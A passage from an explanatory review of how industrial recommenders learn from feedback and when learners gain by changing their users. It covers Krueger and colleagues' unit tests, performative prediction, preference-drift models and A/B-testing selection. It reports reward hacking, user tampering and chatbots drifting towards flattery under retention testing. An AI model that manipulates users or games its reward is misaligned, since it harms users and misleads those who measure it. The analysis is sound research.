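where the gap is the time until the person comes back to the home page and c sets the time scale. With γ = 0.9 and c = 1 day, a visit two days later counts for 81% of its value. The predicted value of that visit includes the visits after it, up to a limit of N days, though the researchers do not give N. They trained new models periodically on the data that the previous model had collected and then pushed them to the servers. Each round could therefore improve on the strategy of the last.

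In a three-week live test, the small share of users who got the long-horizon ranker had sessions with significantly more engagement time than users who got the myopic one. Both rankers used the same network design and inputs, so the comparison isolates the effect of the objective unusually well. But it can't show whether engagement rose because the ranker found videos that suited people better over several visits or because it made people more inclined to watch.

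YouTube later put a continuously trained long-horizon system on its Watch page, followed by the Home and Shorts pages. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, explain that it combines other models' short-term predictions into a final ranking. Its main reward is users' satisfaction with what they watch, added up over time with a discount. For each video, it estimates the *lift*, which is the future reward if the person clicks minus the future reward if they leave the page without clicking. The second quantity matters because someone who leaves the page may return to YouTube through a search. The system then orders videos by

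P(click) ÷ (P(click) + P(leave)) × lift

Suppose one video has a 10% chance of a click, a 5% chance of making the person leave and a lift of 6, which gives it a score of 4.0. Another has a 5% chance of a click, a 1% chance of making the person leave and a lift of 5. It scores 4.2, so it ranks first.

The system trains on sequences of behaviour from the past few days, taken from a small slice of traffic, such as 1%. Each experimental version gets its own slice, so it learns from the results of its own rankings. The earlier candidate generator mostly lacked this *on-policy data*. Engineers test the model's quality offline before pushing it to production. The first version raised YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21% over a hand-designed formula, and the formula above added a further 0.66%. Wu and colleagues keep the model small, at roughly 10,000 parameters, because the models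 that feed it handle most of the behaviour prediction.

### Conversions at Meta

*Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) describes a system at Meta that works alongside an auction, where bidders compete to have their items recommended. The system normally weights each bid by the chance of an immediate *conversion*, such as a purchase or a subscription. The researchers added an estimate of later conversions. A conversion earns a reward of 1, each time step is 24 hours, and later rewards count for less.

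The estimate, called Q, satisfies

Q(s, a) = reward now + γ × expected value of the user's next state

so the system can learn it one day at a time from logged behaviour, without waiting to see a user's whole future. It estimates future conversions under the existing auction and then tilts the auction towards recommendations with higher estimates. In theory, repeating this many times would lead to the best possible long-run strategy. Xu and colleagues took a single step because the auction is a main source of revenue and the company did not want to stray far from it. Conversions improved significantly in a six-week live test.

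Xu and colleagues explain that a good policy raises long-run conversions partly by "transitioning users to states with a higher propensity to convert". This is an incentive to influence users, in the sense introduced earlier, and they state it openly as part of the objective. A useful recommendation could bring a customer back without changing their tastes, and the mathematical model even assumes that people's wider interests evolve independently of the recommender. But the reward is the same however a recommendation leads to a later conversion. A single improvement step, though, gives the system limited scope to develop an elaborate strategy.

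Companies can also choose immediate signals that correlate with later engagement. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes Pinterest's framework for comparing and combining several such signals, on the grounds that no single signal captures long-term value. Saves and downloads are especially informative at Pinterest, where people often go for inspiration.

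### Generative recommenders

Several of the most detailed recent accounts describe *generative recommenders*. These models represent each item as a short series of codes and recommend an item by generating its codes one by one, much as a language model generates a sentence. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has built several. According to *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), its OneRec model uses three codes per video and was handling about a quarter of the requests on Kuaishou's main app and its Lite version.

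OneRec keeps training on a live stream of user behaviour in two ways. It learns to predict what people watched, after discarding the half of viewing sessions with the shortest playing time. It also does reinforcement learning on a random 1% of those users. The model generates 512 candidate videos for each of them, and a separate *reward model* scores each video on the person's predicted response, combining clicks, likes, viewing and other signals. Training makes the model more likely to generate the videos that score above the average of the 512. The service that generates these candidates receives new parameters every 1,000 training steps.

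OneRec's reinforcement learning has a very short horizon because the reward model scores one video at a time. Users' reactions reach it indirectly, through the reward model. If OneRec changed someone's tastes, the reinforcement learning would not benefit until the reward model predicted that person's new reactions, and even then it would not credit the earlier videos that caused the change.

*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) lists potential *reward hacking* as a limitation of the first version of OneRec: the recommender could find videos that the learned reward model overrated. The second version also takes rewards directly from users' feedback. It raised time spent by 0.467% in the main app and 0.741% in the Lite app.

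*Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the reward for Kuaishou's advertising system, GR4AD, as expected revenue per thousand showings. A reward model trained on real showings estimates this figure for lists of candidate adverts, including some random ones. This happens away from the live service, so the system can explore without showing users poor adverts. The supervised part of the training gives more weight to users with high long-term advertising value, but the reinforcement learning scores only the current list.

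GR4AD, which serves over 400 million users, combines supervised and reinforcement learning in one continuous stream and sends new parameters to its servers "in real time". Xue and colleagues do not report how long an update takes. In live tests, supervised training raised revenue 2.80% over the older system, and adding their reinforcement-learning method increased the total gain to 3.86%.

Two 2026 papers describe similar arrangements for Kuaishou's live streams. In *TAGR*, the advert generator and its reward model keep learning from the same data stream and are periodically copied to the serving machines. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* reports continuous training on a 30-second sliding window of data. The window shows how fresh the training data are, not how often users get a new model.

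*Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina, Ulianova and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer timings for a model behind an endless personalized feed on Yandex Music. An update starts every ten minutes and takes tens of minutes to finish, so the model in use has typically learned from events less than an hour old. It learns to copy the scores that a larger *teacher* model, which needs too much compute to serve to everyone, gives to possible tracks. The teacher is also updated daily. Lipkina and colleagues compare the teacher to a reward model but say their method is supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning.

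In a live test with 8% of eligible users in each group, Gryphon-v2 increased the number of people who listened for at least seven minutes a day by 1.41%. Listening time rose by 1.62%, and the share of unfinished tracks fell by 9.65%. But Gryphon-v2 also replaced more than 15 candidate generators and two ranking stages, so the test doesn't show how much the ten-minute updates contributed. Lipkina and colleagues did not measure long-term effects or the diversity of artists.

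Frequent updates are still awkward to deliver at this scale. *RecoGEM* (2026) describes a serving system for generative recommenders. At each update, its earlier version rebuilt the whole program that runs the model, and during the rebuild the delay on the slowest 1% of requests was two to three times as long. The current version prepares and checks the new model separately before switching to it. *Latent Residual Reasoning for Ranking in Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes another large platform, which updates daily by training only a small added component while the main ranking model stays frozen.

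### Update intervals and horizons compared

In the table, the horizon is the period over which training sums reward. "Immediate" means training counts only the response to the current item or list.

| System | Feedback signal | Update interval | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's Monolith, Liu and colleagues | Clicks and other actions | Minutes for embeddings, daily for dense weights | Immediate |
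| YouTube candidate generator, Chen and colleagues | Clicks, watching and other activity | Continuous training on logs under 24 hours old; release interval undisclosed | 4–10 hours |
| YouTube ranker, *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* | Engagement | Periodic; interval undisclosed | Up to N days; N undisclosed |
| YouTube final ranking, Wu and colleagues | Satisfaction with watched videos | Continuous training on the past few days | Long-term, discounted |
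| Meta's auction, Xu and colleagues | Conversions | Learns from logged data | Long-term, discounted in 24-hour steps |
| Kuaishou's OneRec, *OneRec Technical Report* | Viewing, plus a learned score for engagement | Continuous training on a live stream | Immediate |
| Kuaishou's GR4AD, Xue and colleagues | Engagement with adverts, plus estimated revenue | "Real time"; interval undisclosed | Immediate |
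| Yandex Music's Gryphon-v2, Lipkina and colleagues | Likes and long listens, plus a teacher's scores | Every ten minutes; teacher daily | Immediate |

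## How can a learner gain by changing its own users?

Half of the systems in the table above train only on the response to the current item or list. Such a learner is not rewarded for how a recommendation affects a user's later behaviour, so it should not learn to change its users for later gain. Krueger and colleagues tested this in small simulations and found that it mostly held with ordinary training. But when they added a second layer of training that copied the best learners in a group, supposedly myopic learners began to give up immediate reward for an easier task later, even though the reward rules had not changed.

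### Shifts that the learner causes

Supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict known outcomes, normally assumes that examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Winter breaks that assumption for a crash predictor trained on summer driving, but the predictor doesn't cause the change in conditions. *Auto-induced distributional shift* (ADS) is a change in a learner's input data that the learner's own behaviour causes.

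A recommender can cause two kinds of shift. *Covariate shift* changes P(x), the mix of users x. Krueger and colleagues give the example of an outlet whose inflammatory stories attract readers with extreme views and alienate moderate ones. *Concept shift* changes P(y|x), the probability that a given user x clicks item y. People tend to rate a fake news story as more accurate if they have seen it before (the illusory truth effect), so showing one may make a reader more interested in similar stories.

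A click predictor's accuracy can rise without the model improving, either because some users leave or because their tastes change. Suppose a site has 50 football fans, whose clicks the model predicts correctly 90% of the time, and 50 general readers, whose clicks it predicts correctly 60% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 75%. If half of the general readers leave, accuracy rises to 80%. It also rises to 80% if they all stay but their tastes narrow until the model predicts their clicks correctly 70% of the time.

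Auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) can be harmless, and some products are designed to cause it. A system that warns drivers of an imminent collision can make its own predictions wrong because the drivers brake. ADS can also be harmful. In one set of hospital data, asthma patients had a lower predicted risk from pneumonia because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital relied on that prediction and treated them less aggressively, their outcomes would worsen, and the data would change as a result. Krueger and colleagues judge a shift by whether it fits the system's purpose. A collision warning is meant to reduce crashes, whereas a news recommender is meant to predict the interests its readers already have.

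### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

The imaginary football site has an incentive to drive general readers away, but a myopic training method may keep that incentive *hidden* because it never connects today's recommendations with next week's mix of readers. Similarly, a machine learning model would score better on its final test if it memorized the answers. Engineers keep the test out of the training data, so the incentive remains but training gives the model no way to act on it.

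A different training method could reveal the incentive, but the learner still might not act on it. Working out which stories drive people away may be too hard, or improving the predictions may increase its reward more. A null result is therefore hard to interpret. If a large recommender does not drive readers away, the incentive may be hidden, or the learner may have failed to find the strategy.

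Krueger and colleagues therefore designed two "unit tests", a software term for small checks of one property. The tests are simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

In the reinforcement-learning test, an agent chooses at every step to cooperate or defect. Its reward depends on that choice and on its own choice one step earlier, which it cannot observe:

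| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | 1/2 | 0 |

In either row, defecting gives 1/2 more reward than cooperating. But an agent that always defects stays in the top row and gets −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. More generally, an agent that cooperates with a fixed probability p gets a long-run average of −(1 − p)/2 per step, which increases with p.

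Cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1, so an agent with discount factor γ gains by cooperating if γ is greater than 1/2. An agent with γ = 0 should always defect, which passes the test. Despite its name, "cooperation" is the unwanted strategy here. On a news site, it would mean showing a story that gets fewer clicks today because it will make the reader easier to please tomorrow.

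The basic learner's policy was a single number, the probability of defecting. It trained with REINFORCE (γ = 0), the method that YouTube adapted for its candidate generator. For a fixed policy, today's choice carries no information about yesterday's, so on average training reflects only the immediate advantage of defecting. These learners passed almost every time.

### How selection brings cooperation back

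*Population-based training* (PBT) adds an outer training loop around the usual one. Many learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. Every T steps, the outer loop ranks them by performance and replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Engineers use PBT to tune those settings, but it also copies the learned parameters, so it can spread a behaviour directly.

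Krueger and colleagues ranked the learners, in populations of 10 to 1,000, by their reward on the last step of each interval. With large populations and short intervals, many learners now cooperated more often than they defected. A larger population is more likely to include a learner that cooperates unusually often by chance, and a shorter interval gives the outer loop more opportunities to copy it.

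PBT produced cooperation even when T was 1 and each ranking depended on a single reward, so the outer loop cannot matter only because it evaluates learners over a longer period. The formula −(1 − p)/2 suggests why a single reward can be enough. A learner that usually cooperates probably cooperated on the previous step too, so its current reward tends to be higher than that of a learner that usually defects.

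The paper's appendix gives an example that starts with five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so PBT copies it over another agent. On the next step, the copy earns 1/2 because the agent it replaced had just cooperated, but the original defector earns −1/2. If we continue the example under the same rules, both defectors earn −1/2 on the following step, while the three cooperators still earn 0. PBT then replaces the defectors one at a time with copies of cooperators until no defectors remain.

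To separate the effect of time from the effect of correlation, Krueger and colleagues replaced PBT with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximize total reward over the last T steps. This produced cooperation only when T was greater than 1. The payoffs are consistent with this result. From the same starting point, cooperating for T steps earns T/2 − 1 more than defecting for T steps, which is a loss of 1/2 when T = 1 and a gain of 4 when T = 10.

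### Q-learning and correlated actions

The other control experiment had no outer loop and used *Q-learning*, which keeps an estimate of how much reward each action brings. The agent took the action with the higher estimate, except on 10% of steps, when it chose at random. As before, γ was 0.

If cooperation and defection were equally common on the previous step, the estimates would be the averages of the columns in the reward table, which are 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating. The agent would then defect. But this kind of agent repeats one action until the other action's estimate becomes higher, so most of its defections follow defections and get −1/2, while most of its cooperation follows cooperation and gets 0. Defecting can then look like the worse choice, even though it always gives a higher immediate reward.

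Such an agent does not settle completely on cooperation. While it is mostly cooperating, its occasional random defections earn 1/2 and raise its estimate for defecting. Once that estimate is the higher of the two, the agent switches to defecting and earns −1/2 repeatedly, which lowers the estimate again. In three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues plot, the two estimates stayed almost equal and the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Both estimates stayed around −0.07, which is the average reward for an agent that cooperates 86% of the time.

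The effect lasted when the researchers extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000, but it depended on a contrived start. They gave each agent one artificial memory of defecting twice in a row and fixed the initial state as "cooperated last step". Even then, only 10 agents in a larger set of 30 runs mostly cooperated. Without such a start, every agent learned to defect. Setting γ to zero therefore does not guarantee a myopic learner, though the Q-learning result alone gives little reason to expect learners to develop foresight by accident in practice.

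### The supervised-learning test

Recommenders often learn by predicting clicks, so the second unit test uses prediction. At each step the learner predicts two random numbers, each with mean 0, and its loss is the squared error. Predicting 0 for both minimizes the expected loss on that step. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 on the next step instead of having variance σ².

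Predicting 0 for both numbers gives an average total error of σ² + 1. Always predicting just over 0.5 for the second number gives about 1.25. This adds 0.25 to the error on the second number but removes all the variation in the first. The worse prediction therefore gives a lower total error in the long run whenever σ² is greater than 0.25. The learner gains by making its future data easier to predict, much as the football site would gain by losing its general readers.

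Ordinary gradient descent passed this test too, because each update pulls the second prediction back towards 0. Under PBT with large populations, many learners predicted values above 0.5.

### Context swapping

To remedy this, Krueger and colleagues use *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. If learner A cooperates, it loses the 1/2, and learner B, which arrives next, gets the benefit. Because PBT ranks learners against each other, A's lower reward and B's higher reward both reduce A's chance of being copied. The method works cleanly only if there are more learners than steps in an interval, so that no learner returns before the next ranking to a copy it has altered.

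In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of learners without PBT. It also stopped Q-learning from ever settling on cooperation. It worked less well with only ten learners and an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The technique relies on the copies being interchangeable. Two copies of the prisoner's dilemma differ only in the last action taken, so a learner can move between them without relearning anything. Groups of human readers differ much more, which mattered in the next experiment.

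### A simulated news site

The researchers then built a toy news recommender with ten user types and ten article types. Each user type has a loyalty score, which determines how often those users visit, and a list of interests. A small neural network learns to predict which article a visitor will click and uses its predictions to choose what to put on top.

After each visit, the loyalty of the visitor's user type rises by 0.03 times their interest in the top article. Their interest in that kind of article rises by 0.003, and the simulation then rescales their interests to keep the overall size the same. Suppose a user type's interest in football is 0.5 and the site shows them a football story. Their loyalty rises by 0.015, which makes them about 1.5% more likely to be the next visitor relative to any other type. Their interest in football rises to about 0.502 after rescaling, and every other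 interest shrinks by about 0.15%.

Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials, each with 20 recommenders that started with identical audiences. Every ten steps, population-based training (PBT) replaced the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate. In a matching set of trials, the same recommenders trained without PBT. The recommenders trained with PBT became accurate sooner and were more accurate overall. Their user bases and their users' interests also changed faster, and those interests ended up further from where they started. In a typical run, a single type of user made up nearly the whole audience after a few hundred steps.

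Part of that difference could be a side effect of better prediction. An accurate recommender more often puts a user's favourite topic on top, which in this simulation automatically increases both loyalty and interest. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders at the same accuracy. PBT caused less shift than ordinary training below about 60% accuracy and more above it. They conclude that only fairly strong recommenders could exploit the incentive. The comparison only partly separates the two explanations, because shifts build up over time and the two groups reached any given accuracy at different times.

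Context swapping had no significant effect here on the speed or size of the shift under PBT, and it made learning harder without PBT. Krueger and colleagues think it doesn't suit this environment because the 20 audiences grow more different over time, so the best predictions for one may be wrong for another. A recommender that switches audiences at every step has to keep predicting for unfamiliar people.

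Krueger and colleagues stress that they built changes in users into the simulation, so the experiment does not show whether recommendations change real people. It tested whether a different training method could increase those changes while the performance measure stayed the same. The result held only if the initial audience was roughly even and the mix of users changed faster than their interests. The study did not test a deployed recommender. In the simulation, selection favoured networks that happened to shift users in useful ways, without any planning. This is a weaker finding than *user tampering*, in which a recommender learns to change preferences for later reward.

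### Learning and steering

A separate line of theory, *performative prediction*, studies models whose predictions affect the outcomes they predict. Its first paper appeared in 2020, a year after Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues presented an early version of their argument, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, at a workshop.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, split a model's error after deployment into two parts:

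error after deployment = error on current data + change in error because the model moves the data

A model can reduce the first part by *learning* to predict people better as they are, and the second by *steering* them towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

The distinction helps explain why retraining and selection can have opposite effects. Suppose a model estimates the probability θ that readers will click a story, and the page gives the story more prominence the higher θ is, so that the true probability of a click is 0.2 + 0.4θ. A model that starts with θ = 0 gives the story the least prominence, and 20% of readers click it anyway. Retraining raises θ to 0.2, the story moves up the page, and 28% click. The next round raises θ to 0.28. The estimates approach 1/3, where the predicted and actual click rates are equal.

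Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call such a point *performatively stable*, meaning that no other model does better on the data that the model itself produces. They compare it to an echo chamber. But a stable model is not necessarily the best one. The average squared error is 0.222 at the stable point, θ = 1/3, compared with 0.200 at θ = 0. The first model, at θ = 0, was wrong about every click, but burying the story made clicks rarer and therefore easier to predict.

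A company that compared the two models on data logged under θ = 1/3 would measure an error of 0.333 for the θ = 0 model and reject it. If it deployed both models and compared their live errors, it would choose θ = 0. Choosing between models by their live results therefore favors a model that lowers its error by steering users, which retraining did not do.

Retraining does not always settle like this. The theorem Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present requires people's behaviour to respond weakly enough to changes in the model, and it assumes a convex loss, roughly one with a single valley. A neural network's loss is generally not convex in its parameters, though later proofs relax the convexity requirement.

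Steering also makes it harder to learn about people outside the system. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider an app whose predictions affect both its existing users and the wider public who might join. In the worst case, existing users behave as the model predicts while everyone else does the opposite, so the app's own data make the model look better than it is. They prove limits on how wrong such a model can be, and find a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. They also show that retraining on the distorted data can tighten these limits.

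### How much protection does a short horizon give?

Krueger and colleagues assume that a truly myopic learner has no incentive to cause a shift, because the benefits come later. Carroll, Foote and colleagues argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) that this is only partly right. In their model, how a person evaluates recommendations can change, and the system may influence it.

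An example from Carroll and colleagues supports a short horizon. A system can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The first conspiracy video gives a reward of −100, because Bob hates it, but each later one gives 100. The total is −100 after one video, 0 after two and 100 after three, so influencing Bob yields a net gain only if the system counts at least three steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a broader version of this for a simple class of problems with two possible sets of preferences. If the change is permanent and the changed person would yield a higher average reward than the unchanged person could, a long enough horizon always makes it worthwhile for the system to change them.

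In their clickbait example, by contrast, a learner with a horizon of one step chooses the misleading story, as with the lurid headline earlier, and the reader ends up disillusioned. A longer horizon corrects this, but it might then let the learner gain from some slower form of influence, such as encouraging addictive use.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as an incentive. Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy changes the person compared with doing nothing. Clickbait meets that definition. On Krueger and colleagues' account, the learner has an incentive to show the headline, and the reader's disillusionment is a side effect that earns the learner nothing. The reader is worse off either way, but the distinction affects the choice of remedy, since hiding future rewards could remove the incentive in Bob's case but would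 not stop the clickbait.

Carroll and colleagues also point out that it is often unclear whether a system is truly myopic. In the unit tests, for example, an engineer who read only the basic learner's code would have seen γ = 0 and found nothing to worry about.

*Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) shows that a language model's outputs can affect the world, and so its later outputs, while the model is in use and its weights stay fixed. This feedback can lead the model to pursue an objective in ways that cause harmful side effects.

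### Could A/B testing act as an outer loop?

Companies rarely need to run PBT on their users to select between models, because they already run A/B tests. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) quotes two engineers' account of how Netflix tests algorithms. When a new algorithm passes offline tests, Netflix runs an A/B test, gives the algorithm to everyone if users' behaviour improves, and then repeats the process with the next candidate.

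This process shares the main features of the outer loop in the unit tests. Several versions run side by side, the company ranks them by live results, and the winner replaces the loser. The live tests described earlier generally lasted between one and six weeks. If a version's recommendations made people click more in the second week of a test, those extra clicks would count toward its result, even if its own training counted only immediate clicks. Users also normally stay with one version for the whole test, so each version's results reflect how it has changed its users. Context swapping was designed to break this link between a version's results and its earlier effects on users.

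For recommenders, the comparison is an inference from Krueger and colleagues' experiments, which did not include A/B tests. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the argument for chatbots: if updates were random mutations, keeping only those that improved user retention would be a form of evolution. An update might keep people coming back by making the chatbot more helpful, but also by making it flatter them or prolong conversations.

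According to the same post, the selection pressure is weak so far because each test supplies at most one bit of information, which is whether to ship the update. By contrast, PBT in the unit tests could rank up to a thousand learners after every step, and it revealed the incentive much less reliably when populations were small. Engineers' updates are also far from random, and many tests compare designs or settings rather than sets of learned parameters. When a company retrains the winning design from scratch, the new model does not inherit what the tested model had learned about shifting its users, but it keeps any tendency that comes from the design.

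A/B tests are also noisy. Netflix bills monthly, so a change that affects whether people stay may take a long time to show its full effect, and *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* warns against launching a test as soon as the offline results look good. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) reports evidence from real experiments of another bias in A/B tests. Another problem is that when both versions train on pooled data, users' reactions to one version alter the other's predictions. Errors like these weaken selection for everything, including steering users.

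None of this rules out a slow drift, over years of testing, toward versions that change their users' habits. A company could check its own records to see whether winning versions had changed users' habits more than losing ones, after adjusting for how well each predicted clicks at the start.

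## When do simulated recommenders shift what users want?

Krueger and colleagues built changes in users' tastes into their toy news site to compare training methods. Other researchers focus on the users. They choose a rule for how a recommendation changes a person's interests, combine it with a recommender and work out the long-run result for both. In most of these models, tastes drift a long way even though the recommender does not plan ahead. A recommender that does plan ahead can learn to change tastes because the change brings later clicks. But whether changing tastes brings more clicks, and which items would change them, depends on the rule the researchers chose.

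### Interest that feeds on itself

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) represent a person's interest in each item as a number μ, which is positive if the person likes the item and negative if they dislike it. Showing an item can change μ. They call interest *degenerate* if it can move arbitrarily far from where it began. They also distinguish two terms that people often use interchangeably. They use *echo chamber* for the effect on a person whose liking or dislike of an item grows stronger with repeated exposure, and *filter bubble* for a system showing only a limited selection of items.

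To study the person alone, Jiang and colleagues imagine a system that always shows the same item. Interest will eventually exceed any limit if it always has some chance of rising when above some threshold and some chance of falling when below it. This condition is very mild. A number that goes up or down by one on each coin toss meets it, although the number also keeps returning to its starting point. For interest to run away permanently, they add two requirements. No single step may exceed a fixed size, and the average step must be clearly upwards once interest is high enough and clearly downwards once it is low enough.

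Some people would not meet these conditions. In a simpler version without chance,

next interest = (1 + k) × interest + b

With k = 0.1 and b = 0, an interest of 1 grows to 1.1, 1.21 and 1.33, and keeps growing. With k = −0.1, it shrinks to 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73, and fades towards zero, as it might for someone who tires of a topic a little each time they see it. Interest settles whenever k is between −2 and 0. The sign of k therefore matters more than anything about the recommender, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that we typically don't know how real people's interests behave.

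In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, a user with interest μ in an item clicks on it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), which is 50% at μ = 0 and 88% at μ = 2. A click adds δ to μ, and a miss subtracts δ. Each item has its own δ, drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01. Jiang and colleagues state that interest in every item diverges, but this is true only of items with a positive δ. If δ is negative, a click lowers interest and a miss raises it, which keeps pulling μ back towards zero.

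Five simulated recommenders each ran for 5,000 steps, showing five items at a time from a pool of 100. Of the two bandits, one used confidence bounds, like LinUCB without the context, and the other used Thompson sampling, which explores by drawing each item's score at random from the range that the data allow. Both soon showed little except the five items that clicks had reinforced most. A third recommender had access to the user's exact interests and always showed the current top five. Because its predictions were better, it shifted the user's tastes faster than either bandit did.

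The recommender that shifted tastes fastest by far ignored current interests and picked the items with the highest δ. Jiang and colleagues point out that this choice also maximizes engagement in the long run. A long-horizon learner that optimized only for clicks would therefore end up making the choices that change the person most. Purely random recommendations also shifted tastes, but slowly.

A larger pool of items slowed drift under the confidence-bound bandit, which has to try every new item before it repeats an old one. With 10,000 items, drift never picked up within the 5,000 steps. A fixed pool can only delay drift, though, because some item must eventually be shown an unlimited number of times. The best remedy tested was to keep exploring at random while adding new items at a steady rate. Exploration did not always help, however. When the recommender had access to the person's interests,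 adding a little noise sped up drift by leading to items with a higher δ, and only larger amounts slowed it.

Jiang and colleagues also tried their models on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings in which earlier researchers had found that recommendations narrowed over time. The results were inconclusive and depended on how they measured interest.

### Preference amplification at Facebook

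In that simulation, a click on one crime series has no effect on interest in another. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) studies a more realistic design, *matrix factorization*, which describes each user and each item with a short list of numbers. Multiplying the two lists together gives a score s. The system predicts that the user will like the item with probability σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), shows high-scoring items more often, and adjusts the user's numbers after each reaction.

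Their main assumption is that people run a little ahead of the prediction. If the system gives an item a better than even chance, the person likes it more than predicted. If the chance is worse than even, the person likes it less. In symbols,

true probability = σ(s) + γ × α × r(s)

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is the person's sensitivity to influence (not the discount factor), and α keeps the result between 0 and 1. The drift function r(s) = 2.33 × s × e^(−s²) is largest for fairly mild opinions and shrinks for firm ones. For a video with a score of 0.5 and a person with γ = 0.5, the system predicts a 62% chance of a like, but the true chance is 0.62 + 0.5 × 0.38 × 0.91, or about 79%.

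The system therefore receives more likes than it predicted and raises its estimate, which also raises the true probability because the formula links the two. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that if the items vary along every feature, the loop has only one fixed point, a user with no preferences at all. From any other start, the numbers representing the user's preferences get larger at every update. In simulations that started from MovieLens ratings, Yahoo ratings and synthetic data, the probability of a like moved towards 1 for items the user liked at the start and towards 0 for the rest, and it moved faster for more sensitive users.

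The proof depends mostly on the assumption that the simulated user has no taste apart from the system's estimate. Under that assumption, the user's taste comes to match whatever the system predicts, and then slightly exceeds it. A real user with a stubborn dislike of horror films could correct a recommender by ignoring the ones it suggests, but the model excludes such users.

The same loop can make a system more likely to recommend rare content. Kalimeris and colleagues simulated 100,000 items, a small share of which represented material a platform would rather not promote, and a user with a slight leaning towards that material. The chance of showing such an item kept rising even when only one item in a thousand was problematic. The recommender reached these items through ordinary ones that resembled them.

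They then tried an intervention on Facebook's video recommender. A classifier identified videos with borderline nudity, which broke no rules but which people might object to after seeing a lot of it. If these made up more than 25% of what a person saw, averaged over a week, the system multiplied their scores by 0.1 in that person's later sessions. The test lasted three weeks, with 37,000 users in the treated group and as many in the control group. Both groups began by seeing about the same amount of this material, and the gap between them widened over time. The treated group's likes, comments and other interactions rose by as much as 2%. (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2021), in *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?*, Facebook's own summary for general readers, drop the "as much as".)

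This test involved real people, but it measured what they saw and how much they interacted, not what they wanted. We would expect a weakening loop to widen the gap, but the loop could have weakened in the system's estimates while people's tastes stayed the same. The rise in engagement also fits the theory poorly. If months of borderline videos had taught these people to like them, removing the videos should have reduced the number of likes on Facebook. It seems at least as plausible that the system had overestimated their interest, or that they had got bored.

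### One rule, worked by hand

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, use a rule simple enough to follow with a calculator. A person's tastes are a list of numbers p, each item is a list q, and both have length 1 in the geometric sense. The person's *affinity* for the item is p·q, which runs from −1 to 1. After each showing,

new p = p + η(p·q)q, rescaled to length 1

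where η sets how impressionable the person is. Tastes move towards an item the person likes and away from one the person dislikes, which psychologists call *biased assimilation*.

Consider someone whose affinity is 0.28 for football and 0.96 for cookery. The system shows only football, so q = (1, 0), and η is 0.5. The first video adds 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.14 to the football number, giving (0.42, 0.96). Dividing by the new length, 1.048, gives (0.40, 0.92). Further videos continue the process:

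| Football videos shown | Affinity for football | Affinity for cookery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.06 |

A simulated user who likes cookery becomes a football fan after about four videos. If the user's affinity for football had started at −0.28, the same videos would have lowered it to −0.40, then −0.55, and on towards −1.

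If the system's reward is the person's affinity for each item shown, the maximum reward per showing is 1. Showing only football falls short of that maximum by about 2.4 points in total, however long the system runs. Showing only cookery would have fallen short by about 0.07. Over thousands of videos the difference is trivial, so the reward hardly distinguishes a system that found out what this person liked from one that made the person like what it showed. Dean and Morgenstern prove more generally that this total shortfall, called regret, stops growing when the system repeats any item for which the person has some positive affinity.

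If each person gets the item closest to their tastes, people's tastes move toward the items the platform stocks, and similar people lose the differences among them. Dean and Morgenstern call this *mode collapse*. In related models where everyone sees the same content, people instead split into two opposing groups.

A different objective rewards the system for keeping a person's tastes close to where they began. No single item can do this unless it matches those tastes exactly, but a random mix of items from either side of them can, because the items' effects cancel out. The proof assumes that the available items are varied enough, that the person becomes less impressionable over time, and that the original tastes are known. The original tastes are hard to learn because every recommendation that reveals something about a person's tastes also changes them.

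### The diagram with a hidden preference

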